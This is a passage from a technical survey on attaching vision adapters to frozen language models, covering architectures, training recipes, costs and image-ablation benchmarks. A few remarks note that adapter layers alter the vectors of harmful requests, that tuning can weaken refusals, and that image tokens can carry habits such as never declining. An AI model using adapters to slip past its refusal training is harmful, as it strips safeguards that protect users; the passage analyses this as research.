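Removing the gates also made training unstable. Tuning the language model lowered the score by 8 points, consistent with the results in Frozen. Spacing the blocks out saved much of the training time and lowered the score only slightly, so the largest Flamingo has a block at every seventh layer. It still has about 10 billion trained weights, alongside 70 billion frozen ones.

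After training, the gates are no longer at zero, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model handles text as it did before. Without an image, the cross-attention has no image features to attend to, but the second equation still applies a feed-forward network to the text vector. The model keeps its original behaviour on text only if the software skips the new blocks.

Meta used the same approach for Llama 3.2 Vision, released in September 2024. According to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta updated the image encoder during adapter training but left the language model's weights unchanged. This was meant to keep all the text abilities intact, so that developers could replace Llama 3.1 with the new models. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Llama 3.2 as a Llama 3.1 model that receives images through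 cross-attention, whereas LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 take them as extra input tokens.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper from two months earlier, gives further reasons. Separate teams could work on vision and language in parallel, and Meta avoided the difficulties of training on images and text together. Cross-attention also saved computation, because the language model's feed-forward networks process only the text. In the training data, images averaged 2,308 tokens and their text 192, so with a projector each feed-forward network would have to process all 2,500 positions.

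The drawback is a very large adapter. Meta added a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model, which came to about 100 billion new weights in the version with 405 billion. It trained them on roughly 6 billion image-text pairs. Caption matching neglects spatial detail, so to recover it Meta also added layers to the encoder, combined the outputs of six layers for each patch, and kept training the encoder. The continued training helped most with reading text in images.

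Meta first trained the adapter with the base language model, then swapped in the instruction-tuned weights and continued training. It kept the language model frozen in both stages, so only the encoder and the adapter could learn from the later data, which included preference data and examples meant to improve safety. When an image is present, the adapter's layers directly change the vectors at the positions of the words, including those of a harmful request. The language model's weights still contain its refusal training, but they now process altered vectors.

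### Trained prefixes inside the attention layers

*LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) also inserts the image deep in the model, but with fewer than 2 million trained weights. It starts from a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, and adds a prefix of ten trained vectors before the words in each of the last 30 layers. Each prefix exists only within its own layer. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prefixes contain about 1.2 million weights in total.

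The words draw on the prefix through the model's own attention. Attention normally applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of 1. If prefix and words shared one softmax, any weight on the prefix would reduce the weight on the words. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute two,

weights = [ tanh(g) · softmax(S_prefix) ; softmax(S_words) ]

where S_prefix and S_words are the scores for the two groups and g is a trained gate that starts at 0. At first the prefix has no effect. Later it adds its own contribution, and the words in that layer keep the same weights relative to one another.

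To add an image, Zhang and colleagues take summary vectors from CLIP at several scales and project them to a single vector of the same length as the language model's own. They add this vector to each of the ten prefix vectors in all 30 layers, and train 1.8 million weights in total. Accuracy on ScienceQA, the school science test used for LLaVA, rose from 78.3% with text alone to 85.2% with images, and from 70.4% to 80.3% on the questions that come with a picture.

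Validation accuracy was 83.9% with the zero gate and 40.8% with a random start instead. Guessing gives about 40%, so the random-start run had hardly learned anything, and the gap reflects the stability of training more than the value of the gate in a finished model. Accuracy was 56.0% with prefixes in only the top ten layers, and extending them from 30 layers to all 32 reduced it to 81.0%.

A single vector for the whole image contains little about layout, and repeating it 300 times adds no information. LLaMA-Adapter also differs from a projector in that its prefixes stay active when there is no image. Zhang and colleagues designed them to teach LLaMA to follow written instructions, and in the version for general use they trained the prefixes partly on plain text. The model therefore answers text differently even though every original weight is frozen, so for safety purposes it counts as a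 tuned model unless someone removes the prefixes.

Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026), in *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, make the related objection that LLaMA-Adapter changes the computation inside the attention layers, so software written for the original model must be modified to run it. Their audio design avoids this by writing vectors into the cache where the model already stores its keys and values.

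### Input without an encoder

A model can also work without an encoder, passing raw image patches or stretches of sound into the language model through one affine layer (a matrix plus a constant). According to Kubo and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 handles audio this way. For images, the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 has no encoder, but a 26-billion-weight version has one.

An affine layer can't recognise a letter or an edge in every possible position, so the language model's own layers have to learn visual recognition. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (November 2026), Ge, Li and Qiu measured how much of it those layers learn. They trained models of 158 million to 1.04 billion weights from scratch on 40 billion tokens, half text and half images with text. One linear layer converted each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into input for the model. For comparison, they gave one of the models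 a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and a projector.

A falling error doesn't prove that such a model uses the image, because it may just be getting better at predicting text. Ge and colleagues therefore scored the same text three times: with the real image, with its patches in random order, and with a plain grey image. If L is the average prediction error, then

global information = L(grey) − L(shuffled)

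layout information = L(shuffled) − L(real)

Shuffling keeps the colours and textures but destroys their arrangement, so reading text counts as layout. A gain of 0.7 nats means the model gives the correct token about twice the probability on average.

On scanned documents, the model with 323 million weights gained 0.06 nats of layout information without an encoder and 0.70 with one. When the patches were shuffled, the two versions had nearly equal errors on five of the six kinds of image, so the encoder's advantage was almost entirely in how the parts of an image fit together. For digits in the answers that had to come from the document, the real image raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, but by at most 3.4 points without it.

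Several substitutes that needed fewer resources failed. Ge and colleagues nearly doubled the amount of document text per training token, and separately made the patches smaller. Neither change improved reading, and neither did larger models within the range they tested. They also put an untrained copy of SigLIP 2 in front of the language model and trained both together. After 8 billion tokens, this copy provided 0.007 nats of layout information on documents, while the frozen, pretrained encoder had reached 0.47. The untrained copy fell short because it lacked the encoder's earlier training, at least over that short run.

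Large-scale training can make up for the lack of an encoder. Ge and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.76 nats on the same documents in three public encoder-free families, Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, against 0.65 to 0.82 in recent models with encoders. NEO and Mono-InternVL started as trained language models and were then trained on at least several hundred million image-text examples, compared with fewer than 20 million for the small models. Mono-InternVL also has separate weights for images inside the language model's layers. Other developers train their models to imitate the output of an existing encoder. These models differ in too many ways to tell which of these choices matters most.

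Without an encoder, therefore, the language model itself or new weights inside it must be trained on visual data. None of the experiments here got useful vision by putting a single affine layer in front of a frozen text model. Someone who wants to keep a released language model's weights still needs an encoder.

### The designs side by side

In the table, an encoder's weights count as trained if its developers trained it together with the adapter. "Added length" is the number of positions one image takes up in the language model's input.

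| Design | Point of insertion | Trained weights | Added length | Text-only behaviour preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector (GLM-5.2 with MoonViT) | Input | 49.5 million | 256 for a 448-pixel square | Yes |
| Frozen | Input, before the text | 40 million, mostly encoder | 2 | Yes |
| Q-Former (BLIP-2) | Input, before the text | 188 million | 32 | Yes |
| Gated cross-attention (largest Flamingo) | New blocks at every seventh layer | 10 billion | A marker only | Yes, if the software skips the new blocks |
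| Cross-attention (Llama 3, 405 billion) | New layers after every fourth layer | About 100 billion, plus the encoder | No image vectors | Yes, if the software skips the new layers |
| LLaMA-Adapter with images | Attention in the last 30 of 32 layers | 1.8 million | None; 10 prefix vectors inside each of those layers | No, unless someone removes the prefixes |
| No encoder (models of Ge and colleagues) | Input | The whole model, up to 1.04 billion | 254 on average | No earlier text model to preserve |

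## Training the adapter: data, stages and which weights change

An adapter starts as random numbers or as a copy of another model's adapter, and training fits it to the new language model. The training signal is text. Developers give the system an image, a question and a written answer, and adjust the weights to make the language model more likely to produce that answer.

### The objective

For an image V, an instruction Q and an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ, the language model gives the answer the probability

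p(answer | V, Q) = ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ | V, Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this product. Liu and colleagues included only the answer's tokens and its end marker in the loss. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes every answer, and the model predicts each one from everything before it.

The projector learns from errors in predicting the written answer, since no label specifies what an image token should be. If the answer mentions a red fire hydrant in the snow, training computes the error on those words, passes it back through the language model and adjusts the projector to make "red" and "hydrant" more likely. The projector therefore also learns anything else that makes the training answers more likely, including their length and format, and this had a large side effect in GLM-5.2.

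### LLaVA's two stages

The first stage of LLaVA's training used 595,000 captioned images from CC3M, a collection of about three million pictures from the web. Liu and colleagues chose the images by the noun phrases in their captions. They skipped phrases that occurred fewer than three times and took at most 100 captions for any common phrase, so that frequent subjects would not dominate the data. Each caption became the answer to a request such as "Describe the image concisely." This stage changed only the projector's weights and took up to four hours on eight GPUs.

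Stage two trained the projector and the whole language model for three passes over 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was a hundred times smaller than in stage one. This stage took up to ten hours.

Few examples of this second kind existed in 2023, so Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write them. For each photograph, they gave it several captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each one. They also wrote a few sample outputs by hand, and told GPT-4 to answer as if it were seeing the image and to ask only questions with definite answers. It produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of more complex reasoning. According to *Large Multimodal Models*, ChatGPT had difficulty with the box coordinates, while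 GPT-4 interpreted them well.

One photograph shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. GPT-4 used the captions and boxes to write the question "What challenges do these people face?" and an answer about fitting all the bags into the car. It also wrote a description that puts a backpack near the car's left rear wheel. The boxes place a backpack below the left part of the car, but they don't show which end is the rear. GPT-4 had to guess such details, and LLaVA then learned from them as if they were visible.

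### What each stage added

Liu and colleagues tested how much the instruction data helped, using 90 questions about 30 photographs. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each question from the captions and boxes. It then compared that answer with LLaVA's and gave each a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LLaVA's score is its marks as a percentage of the reference answers' marks.

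| Instruction data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

The descriptions and reasoning examples improved even the answers to conversational questions, from 76.5 to 83.1.

LLaVA's score of 85.1 does not measure how accurately it interprets images, because the judge never had the picture and could miss a false detail that the captions did not contradict. GPT-4 also wrote the test questions by the same procedure as the training data, which favours a model trained to answer in GPT-4's style. On a harder set of 24 varied images with detailed descriptions that people had checked, LLaVA scored 67.3 and BLIP-2 scored 38.1.

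Stage two introduced the new data and began training the language model's weights at the same time, so the jump from 21.5 to 85.1 also does not show that those weights had to change. The chat demonstration worked even with a frozen language model.

To test stage one, Liu and colleagues skipped it and trained directly on ScienceQA, and accuracy fell from 90.92% to 85.81%. The questions are multiple-choice, so the result does not depend on a judge. Accuracy probably fell because an untrained projector feeds the language model noise at the start, and the model's weights adjust to it.

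Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, repeated the comparison with LLaVA-1.5. They asked the models to choose among five similar names for a flower, a pet, a dish or another object. Stage one raised accuracy from 52.8% to 57.9%, and the average on three general tests from 39.3% to 41.2%. With the stronger Qwen2 in place of Vicuna, stage one raised accuracy on names by only 1.6 points and slightly lowered the general score. The quality of the captions hardly mattered. Using detailed captions written by people instead of captions scraped from the web lowered accuracy on names by 1.6 points on average and raised the general score by 0.4 points.

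### The recipe for GLM-5.2

By 2026 developers had far better material to start from. They could reuse projectors already trained for other language models, and they could use existing models to write questions about pictures. Lee and colleagues did both for GLM-5.2, and trained only the projector at every stage.

They began with the projector that connects MoonViT to its original language model, Kimi K2.6. Its output suits Kimi's embeddings, so they needed a map from those to GLM-5.2's. The two models' vocabularies share 95,369 tokens. If eₜ is Kimi's embedding of token t and gₜ is GLM-5.2's, the best map in the least-squares sense is the matrix M and constant c that minimise

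Σₜ ‖M eₜ + c − gₜ‖²

This has an exact solution, which one GPU finds in minutes. The projector's last step is also a matrix and a constant, W₂ and b₂, so the map can be merged into it:

W₂′ = M W₂ and b₂′ = M b₂ + c

The result is a projector for GLM-5.2 with no extra weights. It is only a rough starting point, because such maps fit poorly even for words, as the large errors between Kimi and Qwen3 showed.

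The next step was supervised training on 131,072 multi-turn conversations about images from 13 public sources. Kimi K3 wrote the questions and answers. It was given the images, unlike the GPT-4 model that wrote LLaVA's data.

Baseten had found in an earlier run that short questions and answers worked better than long descriptions. It attributes this to long descriptions containing a lot of wording that the language model would not have produced. This wording keeps the loss high however good the image tokens are, which obscures the signal about the image.

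The last step was reinforcement learning on 16,384 competition-style mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues turned the text of each problem into an image, and the written prompt asked only for a solution to the problem in the image, so the model had to read the image to solve it. They kept only the problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved from the image without access to the known answer.

For each problem, the system wrote eight solutions. In the Qwen3 runs, a solution earned 0.25 for the correct format, 0.25 for containing some reasoning and 0.5 for the right final answer, and nothing at all if the reasoning or the answer was missing. (The GLM-5.2 run used a different mix of rewards and a different judge.) A solution with reward Rᵢ then received the weight

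Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. GLM-5.2's own weights cannot change, so the projector has to change the image tokens until GLM-5.2 responds to them with better solutions. The released projector comes from update 154.

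### A plateau and a sudden fall

Lee and colleagues trained projectors for four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. In the supervised stage, the loss followed the same odd pattern in all four, dropping quickly at first, barely moving for hundreds of steps, then dropping sharply again. In the 14-billion model, it drifted from about 0.95 to 0.80 on the plateau and later settled near 0.16. If these are averages per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 45% to 85% after the plateau. In one run, the loss fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. The second drop came around step 700 of 2,048 in the 8- and 14-billion models and around step 1,100 in the 32-billion model.

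Lee and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. The comparison is loose, because here the training loss was stuck.

When Lee and colleagues removed the image from 16 examples during the plateau, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 4.01, so the model was already relying heavily on the image rather than answering from the question alone. They also varied where the image tokens stood in the input, and whether each could use information from all the others or only from those before it. All four combinations had the same plateau. The loss fell at step 647 in the standard arrangement and at step 1,230 in the slowest, but the final models scored about the same.

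Their explanation is that the projector passes on information from the start but takes a long time to learn a form that the frozen layers can use well. This fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

The plateau also occurred with GLM-5.2. In Baseten's earlier run with that model, which used 66,000 images and a projector that started from random weights, the loss fell sharply at around step 900. In the later run, which started from Kimi's projector, the loss fell smoothly. The better start may explain the difference, but the training data also changed, and the Qwen3 runs plateaued despite having the same kind of start. In *fable-glm-vision*, an independent attempt at the GLM-5.2 recipe, the loss had not fallen sharply after about 800 steps. That is too early to count against the pattern, and the attempt also used different data (screenshots paired with the place to click) and a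 heavily compressed copy of GLM-5.2.

The practical risk in training an adapter is stopping too soon. A developer who stopped training the 32-billion-parameter model after 1,000 steps would have concluded that the method did not work.

### How a frozen model stopped reasoning

GLM-5.2 and the Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before they answer. The 131,072 training conversations contained no reasoning, so Lee and colleagues put the two markers before every answer with nothing between them.

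The adapter learned this format along with the content. Even when the prompt switched reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned in 19% of its answers on MMMU-Pro, a difficult exam with pictures, and in none of its answers on a set of visual puzzles. On MMMU-Pro, the 8-billion model reasoned in 26% of its answers, the 14-billion model in 81% and the 32-billion model in 62%.

These models could still reason, because none of their weights had changed, and their reasoning on text-only questions was unaffected. The loss covered the empty block as well as the answer, so the projector could reduce the loss by producing image tokens that made the closing marker more likely. Those tokens then acted like an instruction to answer immediately.

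The larger Qwen3 models followed the prompt's switch more often, but size alone does not prevent a model from losing its reasoning. In Baseten's earlier run, GLM-5.2, which is far larger than any of them, produced no reasoning in its first four batches of 512 answers during reinforcement learning. One answer in the fifth batch contained reasoning, and after that update reasoning spread quickly and the reward climbed towards 0.8. A reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least once, which would explain both the delay and the fast recovery. Among the Qwen3 models, reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's MMMU-Pro score by about five points and left the largest model's score roughly unchanged.

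This mechanism is not specific to reasoning, so any habit that all the training answers share, such as brevity or never declining a request, could enter the image tokens in the same way. Lee and colleagues compare behaviour learned through an adapter to an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger instruction can override. They conclude that training an adapter is a poor way to guarantee behaviour. For the same reason, a clear instruction may partly undo unwanted habits.

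### Training against a shortened model

Freezing a language model saves the memory needed to update it, but every training step still has to run forward and backward through all its layers. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this computation by training the encoder and projector with a shortened copy of the language model, called a surrogate. They then attach the trained encoder and projector to the full model.

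Yue and colleagues decided which layers to cut by applying the logit lens to text and measuring how far each layer's predictions were from the model's final ones. In Llama-70B, which has 80 layers, the predictions jump around until about layer 40 and then move steadily towards the final prediction. The researchers kept the first 40 layers and the last one, and replaced the 39 between them with a single trainable layer. The resulting surrogate model has 37 billion weights.

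They first trained this replacement layer together with the projector, on about a million instructions with and without images. Next they froze the surrogate and trained the projector and the last eight layers of a CLIP encoder. In this stage, the loss also had to cover some of the chat format's special markers, because the system followed questions poorly without them. Finally, they connected the encoder and projector to the original Llama-70B without further training.

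| What Yue and colleagues trained | POPE | MMBench | GQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, using the full Llama-70B | 83.4 | 58.8 | 54.4 | 47.4 |
| Encoder, using the surrogate, then attached to Llama-70B | 86.8 | 65.6 | 51.9 | 40.0 |
| Llama-70B itself | 84.9 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 53.0 |

The encoder trained on the surrogate did better than one trained on the full model on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, and on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test. It did worse on GQA and VizWiz, which use open questions about photographs. The answers to those questions should be a word or a short phrase. A frozen chat model doesn't reliably answer that way, so answer format may partly explain why it scored lower than the tuned model.

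The encoder's performance in the full model depended heavily on which layers the surrogate replaced. Yue and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Llama-3B. When they replaced early layers instead of late ones, the encoder scored 63.2 on POPE with the surrogate but only 2.7 with the full model, which often replied that there was no image. With the late layers replaced, the score rose from 70.4 with the surrogate to 80.1 with the full model. In another run, they kept the early layers but trained them, and the encoder scored 84.4 with the surrogate but 22.3 with the full model. An encoder and projector trained with a surrogate fit the exact weights of the early layers, so they may stop working if someone later tunes those layers.

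The method also speeds up ordinary training of the whole system. Tuning Llama-70B in the usual way took 34.79 hours on 128 GPUs. When Yue and colleagues started from the encoder trained on the surrogate, they needed a fifth of the data for that last stage and 19.17 hours in total, and the average score was slightly higher. The main limitation is the size of the surrogate. For Qwen2.5-72B, where the predictions settle later, the surrogate would need 56 billion weights, and for small language models the saving does not justify the extra work.

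### When to unfreeze the language model

Most developers of vision-language models train the language model at some point. In the documentation for NVIDIA's *Llama Nemotron Nano VL 8B*, the encoder, projector and language model are all trainable by default during supervised fine-tuning.

There is good reason to tune the language model if vision is the priority. Yue and colleagues scored six points higher on MMBench by tuning Llama-70B than by attaching an encoder to the frozen model. Ghosh and colleagues varied only stage one, training the projector alone for the first fifth of the steps and then unfreezing the language model for the rest. Accuracy on similar names rose from 68.0% to 73.4%, while the general average barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.9%. All their models had a tuned language model by the end of stage two, so the 5.4-point gain measures the benefit of unfreezing earlier, not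 the full gap between a frozen model and a tuned one.

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Google, 2026) also reports that freezing a text-only model seems to limit how well it understands other inputs. The paper is about models that turn text, images and sound into vectors for search. These models don't write answers, so the finding is indirect evidence about chat models.

Frozen and Flamingo had the opposite result: both got worse when their developers tuned the language model. A shortage of images can't fully explain the difference, because Ghosh and colleagues used fewer than Frozen's developers did. However, Frozen's language model was adjusting to an encoder that was not yet trained. Ghosh and colleagues used a pretrained encoder, trained the projector first, and used instruction data after the captions.

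The main argument against unfreezing the language model is that it can damage performance on text. After Yue and colleagues tuned Llama-70B in the usual way, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.6 to 79.4. With the shorter tuning that followed surrogate training, it scored 82.5. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compared released vision-language models with the text models they came from, and found losses of ten points or more on several tasks that require an exact output format. Further training on text alone did much less harm, so the images seem to be part of the cause. Tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

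Training on images does not always make a model worse at text tasks. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model's accuracy at finding items in a written list rose from 37.2% to 69.5% after it was trained on the same task with images. However, the list task was artificial, and the later part of the training included text as well as images.

Developers can also repair some of the damage, usually by mixing ordinary text into the training data. *LinguDistill* (2026) keeps a frozen copy of the original text model as a teacher and trains the tuned model to match its predictions. Applying this to every example made the model worse at reading text in images, because the teacher cannot process images and gives bad guidance there. When the training left out the teacher's signal for documents and other images of text, scores on three text-only reasoning tests rose by 14% to 21% relative to the tuned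 model.

Two attempts to use LoRA as a compromise went badly. Yue and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 8 to two of the attention matrices in each layer of Llama-70B. Each step took 14.2 seconds instead of about 20.5, but the model did not learn in fewer steps, and they judged LoRA's capacity too small for the move from text to images. They write that much larger LoRA matrices in every layer can close the gap in quality, but that training then takes about as long as full fine-tuning.

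The other attempt, described in the model card *nemo-vision-9b-v2 projector*, is an adapter for a 9-billion-weight NVIDIA model. Its author trained a projector of 129 million weights through both of LLaVA's stages with the language model frozen, and also tried two versions with LoRA. The test measured loss on human-written captions for 200 new images, and a lower loss is better.

| Version | Caption loss |
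|---|---|
| Untrained projector | 3.850 |
| Trained projector, language model frozen | 3.363 |
| LoRA on the attention layers | 4.536 |
| LoRA on the attention layers and others | 4.177 |
| NVIDIA's own 12-billion vision model | 2.864 |

The author rejected both LoRA versions because they damaged text performance and added nothing to vision. That was clearly the right choice for this model, but the results are weak evidence about LoRA in general. Both versions did worse than a projector that had learned nothing, so something probably went wrong in their training. The language model is also unusual, because NVIDIA had cut it down from a larger one and only four of its layers use attention. NVIDIA's own vision model did best, but it is larger, had NVIDIA's full training and uses seven times as many image tokens, so its lead doesn't show how much tuning helps.

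LoRA has one advantage over full fine-tuning for protecting text behaviour. The software can switch off the added matrices when a conversation contains no image, so only conversations with images run on changed weights.

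## What an adapter costs and what the model can then see

Published costs for training an adapter in 2026 range from $20 to about $2,000. They are low because developers reuse an existing encoder, an existing language model and much of the data, and because a small adapter needs few examples. How much the model can then see is harder to measure, because a strong language model can answer many questions about a picture without receiving it.

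### What developers spent

LLaVA's two training stages took at most 112 GPU-hours on eight A100 GPUs. LLaVA-1.5, which uses larger images, took about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second on the same hardware, or about 208 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million public examples and found that randomly dropping up to 75% of the data did not significantly reduce performance.

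The cheapest of the 2026 projects added vision to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI text model with 20.9 billion weights. *gpt-oss-vl-exp* reports a cost of about $20 for seven A100 GPU-hours, including failed launches. At the same hourly rate, LLaVA's training would cost about $320. The developer trained a projector of 16.5 million weights for a SigLIP 2 encoder, then added 8 million LoRA weights to the language model's attention layers. The finished model sometimes called an orange cat a pig or a rabbit. It answered about 40% of 24 test questions correctly, but with so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 60%.

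*GPT-OSS-20B-Vision*, by Kaufmann, describes adding vision to the same language model in 3.5 days on one DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop machine. Kaufmann used QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a compressed copy of the model, and released the result with 22% of the training done. The released model recognises objects and describes simple scenes, but it can't count accurately or read fine print. Kaufmann estimates that $3,000 of GPU time would finish this model and a larger one based on gpt-oss-120b.

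Kaufmann tuned the language model because training only a projector had produced gibberish. gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kaufmann concludes that a frozen router sends image tokens to the wrong experts, and that projector-only training therefore fails on all such models. But GLM-5.2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its projector works with every original weight frozen. Even gpt-oss-20b, before the LoRA stage of *gpt-oss-vl-exp*, reasoned about a parallelogram using labels that appeared only in the picture. Kaufmann's run may have failed for another reason, such as ending on a loss plateau like those the Qwen3 models went through.

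Routers can still cause extra work. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion weights, routes text partly by each token's number in the vocabulary, which image tokens don't have. *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4* therefore gives image tokens numbers from a fixed set of 64. Its developer, a480 from the browser-agent company WebBrain, trained a projector of 40.1 million weights on 100,000 examples. The project page doesn't list the cost. *Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision via a 40M-Parameter Connector*, a short summary from Daily News, puts it at $2,000 but gives no source, so that figure is a rough indication at best.

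The best-documented small project is an adapter for Laguna-S-2.1, a 117-billion-weight coding model from the company poolside. In *laguna-s-2.1-vision*, numinousmuses reports that training the adapter's 35.4 million weights took 3.3 hours on four B200 processors, or 13 GPU-hours.

The only compute figure for GLM-5.2 is a total that includes other models. Lee and colleagues used about 4,800 H100, 940 H200 and 120 B200 GPU-hours for all their reported experiments, which covered seven language models and several comparison runs. Preliminary and failed work used more GPU time beyond this total.

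In *MEDGPT-OSS*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) joined CLIP to gpt-oss-20b to make a biomedical model. For most of the run they trained all the weights rather than only an adapter, and training took 335 hours on eight B200 GPUs.

| System | Language model | Trained weights | Examples | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 billion | Projector, then the language model too | 1.2 million | 208 A100 GPU-hours |
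| *gpt-oss-vl-exp* | 21 billion | 24.5 million, including LoRA | Not given | 7 A100 GPU-hours |
| Laguna-S-2.1 Vision | 117 billion | 35.4 million | 132,480 | 13 B200 GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with MoonViT | 284 billion | 40.1 million | 100,000 | Not given |
| MEDGPT-OSS | 20 billion | All | About 27 million | 2,682 B200 GPU-hours |

MEDGPT-OSS took about 200 times as many GPU-hours as the Laguna adapter and used about 200 times as many examples. Both projects processed roughly 10,000 examples per GPU-hour. The models and example lengths differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that adapters take little compute mainly because they need so little data.

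### Paying to run the frozen model

Freezing the language model saves a lot of memory but much less arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, each trained weight needs 16 bytes to hold the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. At that rate, training all of Laguna would take about 1.9 terabytes. Training only its projector takes 0.6 gigabytes, plus 219 gigabytes for the frozen weights and some working memory. The arithmetic falls by only about a third, because training the projector still requires forward and backward passes through the language model.

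The frozen model therefore determines what hardware a developer needs. The compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that a480 distributes takes up 168 gigabytes, but the software for running compressed weights could not pass an error signal back to the projector. So a480 had to train with an uncompressed copy, which takes up about 568 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

Others shrink the language model for training. *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* describes a copy of GLM-5.2 that keeps 32 of the 256 experts in each layer and is compressed to about 194 gigabytes. The projector may then learn to suit the smaller model instead of the full one. Yue and colleagues had that problem when the early layers of their shortened Llama differed from those of the full model. Removing experts also changes the early layers.

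Running the finished system takes far more hardware than storing the adapter. Baseten's 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 with vision takes up 757 gigabytes and needs eight B200 or H200 processors. The uncompressed *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* takes up about 1.4 terabytes and generates around 80 tokens per second, while a 417-gigabyte edition for smaller machines generates about two tokens per second. One user on NVIDIA's developer forum adapted Baseten's 4-bit version to run on four DGX Sparks. Anyone who already runs GLM-5.2 has nearly all the hardware needed to add vision.

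### What developers borrow, and what they still have to know

The most valuable free component is the encoder. Moonshot AI paid to train MoonViT, which comes with Kimi K2.6 under a modified MIT licence. Numinousmuses reused an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and four of the six parts of its projector. In most of these projects, the language models, training images and serving software are also free to download. Some help costs money. For example, Lee and colleagues used other companies' models to write their questions, check the mathematics answers and judge solutions.

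The work also takes less skill than it used to. A coding agent wrote the *gpt-oss-vl-exp* software for $0.40, though the project still went through six attempts at preparing the data and four failed launches.

It is still hard to judge whether an adapter works. In the Laguna run, the training loss fell from 1.30 after 900 steps to 0.61 after 2,070, while accuracy on MMMU-Pro went from 41.0% to 38.3%. With only 300 questions, that drop could easily be due to chance, but the second half of the training brought no visible benefit. An automatic clean-up had already deleted the 900-step version. Lee and colleagues faced the opposite risk in their Qwen3 runs, that of stopping training before the loss fell.

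### Scores with and without the image

MMMU contains university-level questions with pictures, in subjects from accounting to art. MMMU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options. BLINK contains 14 tasks that rely on perception, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. Lee and colleagues ran all three on GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights, first with the images and then without them (the blind control).

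| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with image | Nemotron-3-Ultra, blind | Nemotron-3-Ultra, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

Adding images raised GLM-5.2's score on MMMU by only 7.8 points. The model could answer most of the questions from their wording, the answer options and its general knowledge. BLIP-2 scored 34.0% on MMMU with images, and GLM-5.2 beats that by almost 30 points without them. Much of the apparent progress in vision since 2023 comes from better language models.

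BLINK better isolates what the models get from the images because its questions give almost no clues to the answers without the pictures, and both models did no better than guessing without them. GLM-5.2's 50.9% is the lower score, but nearly all of the nine points above guessing come from the image.

The difference between the scores with and without images is the share of answers the images corrected minus the share they spoiled. If images correct 20 answers in 100 and spoil 6, the gain is 14 points. GLM-5.2 gained 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro, so it may have used the picture in more than 14.5% of the questions.

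Scores can be misleading without a control. autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b* reports 43.7% on MMMU for a frozen gpt-oss-120b with a trained projector, and *GLM-5.2-VL* reports 52.0%. Both are below the 63.6% that GLM-5.2 reached without images. The settings differ, so this doesn't prove that the images made either model worse, but neither score shows how much the model sees. In another of numinousmuses' experiments, an adapter scored 41.67% on MMMU-Pro with images, higher than the released Laguna adapter's 38.33%, but it also scored 40.0% without usable images, so it was making almost no use of them.

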